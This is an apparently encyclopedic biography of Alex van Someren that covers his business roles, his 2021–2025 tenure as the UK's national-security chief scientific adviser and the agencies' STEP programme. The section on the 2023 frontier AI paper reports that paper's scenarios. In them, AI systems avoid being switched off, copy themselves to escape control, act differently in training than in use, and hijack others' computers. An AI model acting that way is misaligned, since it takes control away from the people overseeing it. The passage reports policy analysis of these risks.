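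The company changed chief executive soon afterwards. By April, Don Mattrick had replaced Paul Terry, who became chief product officer, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Photonic Inc. Appoints New CEO, Chief Product Officer to Drive Commercial Growth*. Mattrick, a former head of the games company Zynga, had joined the board with van Someren. When van Someren became chair, Photonic had announced a $130 million funding round. By July, it had announced the close of a round of more than $200 million, probably the same one with later investors added. Its page *Alex van Someren* still listed him as chair at that time.

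Van Someren, who chairs Photonic, predicted in February that the company "will be the category winner" in large-scale quantum computing. In the same statement, he described it as moving "ever-closer" to a machine on that scale, so it had not yet built one.

His other main role is as a strategic adviser to Paladin Capital Group, an American firm that invests in cybersecurity and related technology. The strategic advisers brief its investment team on security and AI. They include Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Van Someren told Paladin that he hoped to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure "by supporting successful entrepreneurship". The job draws on his experience in government and at Amadeus, since Paladin backs companies that sell to both governments and businesses.

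Former civil servants need approval for many outside jobs under the government's Business Appointment Rules. The rules are meant to stop people from using inside knowledge or contacts for a new employer, or from favouring a possible employer while still in office. They are relevant to van Someren, who moved from advising the intelligence agencies to advising a security investor and a quantum computing company. The government does not appear to have published any advice on his appointments. He may still have sought approval, because the government routinely publishes advice only on its most senior leavers, and individual departments deal with many of the others.

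He is also a judge for the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, an international award, according to the prize's profile of him, *Alex van Someren*. He remains an honorary professor of computer science at the University of Manchester and sits on a Royal Society committee on science and industry.

Van Someren has almost certainly not returned to Amadeus, although one profile suggests he has. In August 2026, the heading of the Centre for Science and Policy's *Alex van Someren* called him a general partner at Amadeus, but the text below it described his investing as work he did before government and listed Paladin as his current job. London Tech Week's 2026 speaker profile, *Alex Van Sommeren*, which misspells his name, calls him a former managing partner of Amadeus.

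The heading has changed since April 2025, when the same Cambridge profile described him as a former government adviser. "General Partner" was his title at the seed fund in 2011, so the Centre's records most likely reverted to an old entry after his government post ended.

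## Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, 2021 to 2025

Van Someren left Amadeus in 2021 to become Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. Most government departments have a chief scientific adviser, a senior official who checks that ministers and civil servants rely on sound evidence. The advisers meet every week with the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who heads the Government Office for Science. Van Someren belonged to this network, but his main job was to advise MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. These agencies publish very little about their scientific work, so the best guides to what he did are the job notices for the post and his predecessor's descriptions of it.

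### What the job involved

The government wanted someone to "lead on advice and delivery of science and technology" for the three agencies, according to *Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security*, a notice from the recruitment firm Saxton Bampfylde that closed on 2 December 2020. The role also included advising ministers and senior officials and bringing in ideas from universities and companies. The notice listed economic prosperity among the aims of the work. Candidates had to be credible scientists, engineers or technologists who could win over people without a scientific background. The notice didn't list a degree or an academic post as a requirement.

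The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) described the post in much more detail in a second notice, *Chief Scientific Adviser (National Security)*. It said the adviser reports to the director of GCHQ, sits on the boards of all three agencies and advises their heads. The adviser also runs the Science, Technology and Engineering Programme (STEP), which the notice calls the agencies' "major transformation effort", oversees a council of outside scientists, and works with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The post was at director general level, the second-highest grade in the civil service, and paid up to £156,163 a year plus allowances.

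This notice is dated only "16 Oct" and seems to survive only on job boards such as Jobijoba. It almost certainly dates from 2024, when the agencies were looking for van Someren's successor. The government published its vacancies page, *We're hiring* (2024), that September and removed an expired advert for a chief scientific adviser at GCHQ from it on 18 October. One line of the notice refers to "Her Majesty's Government", two years after the Queen's death, so the agencies had probably reused some text from an older advert.

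Most of the duties in the 2024 notice already existed when van Someren arrived. *Building the S&T Edge*, a paper by the Office of the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security for a parliamentary committee, describes them. It must date from March to June 2021, because it discusses the Integrated Review published that March and names van Someren's predecessor, Anthony Finkelstein, as the adviser. Finkelstein already sat on the boards of the organisations he advised and had a council of outside scientists. STEP had its funding, and the investment fund was running. All this was in place both before and after van Someren's time, so it was very probably part of his job too.

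It is less clear whom the adviser reported to. Finkelstein was formally affiliated with the Government Office for Science, and an undated Centre for Science and Policy profile, *Alex van Someren*, lists van Someren's former post under the same office. But GCHQ's director announced van Someren's successor. The post may have moved closer to GCHQ over the years, or the agencies may just have become more open about it.

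### A programme he inherited

STEP received four years of funding in the government's 2020 Spending Review. If the money started with the next financial year, it ran from April 2021 to March 2025, which almost exactly matches van Someren's time in office. He therefore took over a programme that Finkelstein's office had already planned.

The plan had four strands, called Underpin, Understand, Shape and Exploit:

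- Underpin paid for research, in fields such as cryptography, behavioural science and protecting sites against drones. It also covered test facilities, including a chamber for measuring 5G antennas.
- Understand involved watching for new technologies and keeping track of other countries' research programmes.
- Shape put money into start-ups and built links with accelerators.
- Exploit was about getting new technology into use, partly by paying companies to adapt their products and run trials with the agencies.

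Shape and Exploit were close to van Someren's earlier work at Amadeus and CyLon. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund invests through commercial venture capital firms, while government experts help the companies and try out their products. If a trial goes well, an agency can become an early customer, which helps with the shortage of first customers that CyLon's start-ups had faced. The agencies see useful technology sooner. Finkelstein's office also wanted to use the fund to keep important technology in British hands when a foreign buyer was interested.

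Under this arrangement, the government may favour a company it has backed over a better competitor, because it is both investor and customer. Van Someren had spent a decade choosing start-ups and sitting on their boards, so he was well placed to notice if this happened. That may be one reason he got the job, but the government doesn't seem to have explained its choice, and nothing public shows which investments he influenced.

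### Advice without much power

The adviser has no executive responsibilities beyond running STEP. The government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* describes the role of all such advisers as "independent challenge" and says their authority comes from their knowledge, standing among scientists and ability to bring experts together.

If an agency wanted to buy a system that van Someren thought wouldn't work, he could ask for the test results, call in outside experts and put his objections to the agency's board, but he couldn't cancel the purchase on his own. Under the guidance, an adviser raises concerns inside the organisation first and can then take them to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service.

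STEP made it harder for him to stay independent. The adviser ran the programme and, according to Finkelstein's office, was also responsible for the quality of the agencies' science, so he had to judge some of his own work. The council of outside scientists that helped evaluate research programmes was a sensible safeguard, but its evaluations don't appear to be public.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about the job. Other departments publish lists of the research questions they want academics to help with, but the agencies had internal "Science Plans", which their scientists and operational staff owned jointly and reviewed every year. The 2024 notice warned applicants of travel restrictions and a "lifelong duty of confidentiality", so van Someren may never be able to describe most of his work. It also stated that the successful candidate would be "publicly avowed", meaning that the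 government would openly name the person, as it does with few others in the agencies. He could therefore speak at conferences under his own name and title.

### The professors before and after him

Finkelstein held the post from December 2015 to June 2021. He was professor of software systems engineering at University College London and had been dean of its engineering faculty, according to his government biography, *Anthony Finkelstein*. Both men specialised in software, but Finkelstein was a career academic, while van Someren had left school at 17 and built companies.

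Finkelstein described the job in some detail in an interview with The Engineer. The Royal Academy of Engineering had offered him to the magazine as someone "like Q from the James Bond films", a comparison he rejected. He said that he ran a large research programme and that people in national security brought him problems to solve. He also studied what Britain's adversaries were doing and whether new technology would help them.

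Some of this work was less exotic than the Bond comparison suggests. Finkelstein gave the example of bollards that protect buildings and crowds from vehicles. They have to withstand a great deal of force, but sinking them deeper makes them more expensive. Another interest was technology that lets people analyse data without seeing the private details. It could make the agencies' work less intrusive but also help their adversaries hide.

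He also argued that the agencies could no longer "do everything behind the barbed-wire fence" and needed help from outside researchers and companies, though he admitted this was "counter-cultural" for them. Replacing him with a venture capitalist took this idea further.

Danielle George, another professor, took over in April 2025. Her field is radio frequency engineering, and she presented the Royal Institution's televised Christmas Lectures in 2014 (UK government, *Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security*). GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, confirmed the appointment on 3 March 2025 (techUK, *GCHQ appoints new Chief Scientific Advisor for National Security*, 2025). George is on a three-year secondment from the University of Manchester, where she still works one day a week (University of Manchester, *Professor Dan George to take up GCHQ role*, 2025).

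George has talked about the job mainly in terms of education and advice. In a 2026 lecture at the defence think tank RUSI, she discussed the role of universities in training engineers and scientists. According to a second-hand summary, SoS-VO's *GCHQ Chief Scientific Adviser Highlights the Critical Role of Science*, she also said that researchers are good at weighing evidence and uncertainty, which matters when governments make decisions about fast-changing technology. Van Someren doesn't appear to have given a comparable public account of the job.

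He was a less conventional choice than either of them. The government's guidance recommends "a distinguished external scientist or engineer", but van Someren's reputation came from his companies, including nCipher, whose products protected the kind of secrets that concern GCHQ. A professor would probably find it easier to judge a research paper or reach a busy academic, but van Someren knew better than most professors whether a small supplier was likely to stay in business. The Royal Academy of Engineering made him a fellow in 2022, about a year into the job.

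Finkelstein has since criticised the government's knowledge of foreign technology. In *Oral evidence* (2025) to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, he called its ability to gather and analyse scientific intelligence "inadequate" and added, "We do not know enough." STEP's Understand strand was supposed to address this weakness, among others. He was talking about the whole government, and mostly about openly available information, so his remark is not a verdict on van Someren, but it suggests that the problem had outlasted STEP's first four years.

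### What is on record from his time in office

Van Someren served for three years and nine months. The 2024 notice offered a three-year term that could be extended to five, so if his appointment had similar terms, the agencies extended it.

His best-documented outside role at the time was consulting for the NATO Innovation Fund. Paladin's *Alex van Someren* mentions the role but does not describe what he did. The fund has €1 billion from NATO governments to invest in start-ups whose technology has both military and civilian uses. The work suited a former venture capitalist, and because allied governments had set up the fund, it was closer to his government job than consulting for a private investor would have been.

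He may also have sat on the council of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, but his government biography, *Alex van Someren*, doesn't mention it.

### The 2023 paper on frontier AI

In October 2023, shortly before the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Government Office for Science published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. It thanked van Someren by name, along with dozens of other contributors. "Frontier AI" was the government's term for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day. The paper summarised the evidence and what experts thought might happen next for policymakers, but did not recommend policies. Officials had consulted more than 50 experts and read the research between April and September.

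The paper is now a record of how AI looked in 2023. Models made regular errors and could not check their own work. Experimental agents such as AutoGPT, which tried to pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, often got stuck in a loop. Experts disagreed about when artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks, would arrive. Their estimates ran from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never come. The officials pointed out that many of the people who expected it early had a commercial interest in it. They preferred to look at what a model could do and how people used it, since a model could be dangerous and still be worse than humans at many things.

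They also wrote five scenarios for 2030. In one, people use freely available AI agents to launch attacks, and some agents hijack other people's data and computers to finish their tasks. In another, AI works much as its operators intend but puts people out of work, and the public turns against it. All five are fairly gloomy, partly by design. Policymakers were meant to test their plans against them, so the officials left out any largely happy outcome and any new government action that might have improved matters.

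Whether AI could threaten humanity's existence was the most contentious question, and the officials found "insufficient evidence to rule out" the possibility. For this to happen, a model would have to gain some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and prevent people from stopping it. They described three ways this might come about. An AI system might pursue a goal in a harmful way and avoid being switched off. One company's model might run so many vital systems that its failure would bring them all down. Or people might hand over control bit by bit until they could no longer take it back.

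Many of the experts thought this very unlikely. The officials' conclusion was also weaker than it sounds, because they gave no probability and little can be ruled out about a technology whose development nobody can predict. More usefully, they listed abilities that would increase the danger, such as a system copying itself to escape human control, improving itself, or behaving differently in training and in use. No agreed tests for these abilities existed at the time. The officials also warned against neglecting clear near-term risks to focus on unpredictable future ones.

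The subject has since become much more prominent in British politics. In July 2026 the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, was preparing to warn that AI might become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade", according to The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). Later that month Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security.

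Van Someren's contribution to the 2023 paper is unclear. Its acknowledgements list people who gave advice, attended workshops or commented on drafts, and he could have done any of these. He was an obvious person for the officials to ask because he was on the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's team. The officials added that the paper did not necessarily reflect the contributors' views. It was unlikely to reflect all of them, since the contributors included Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had begun warning about AI's dangers, and academics who study technology's effects on society.

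### His own views on AI

No statement by van Someren about AI risk has turned up from his time in government. He spoke at AI UK, a conference run by the Alan Turing Institute, but its page on him has only a biography, without a talk title or recording. Falling Walls, a science conference in Berlin, lists him as a 2024 speaker on its page *Alex van Someren*, which also includes none of his remarks. Recordings may still exist. The closest source found so far is his earlier conversation about deepfakes at DLD.

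He also spoke at a Defence and Security Forum event about AI, which Claessen wrote up in the undated *Shaping the Future of AI*. The write-up calls AI a "double-edged sword" for security and raises concerns about machines making life-and-death decisions in war. Claessen doesn't attribute remarks to any of the four speakers, who included the computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt, so these opinions can't safely be credited to van Someren. The write-up mentions a $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong that became public in February 2024, so the event could have taken place in his last year as adviser or after he had left.
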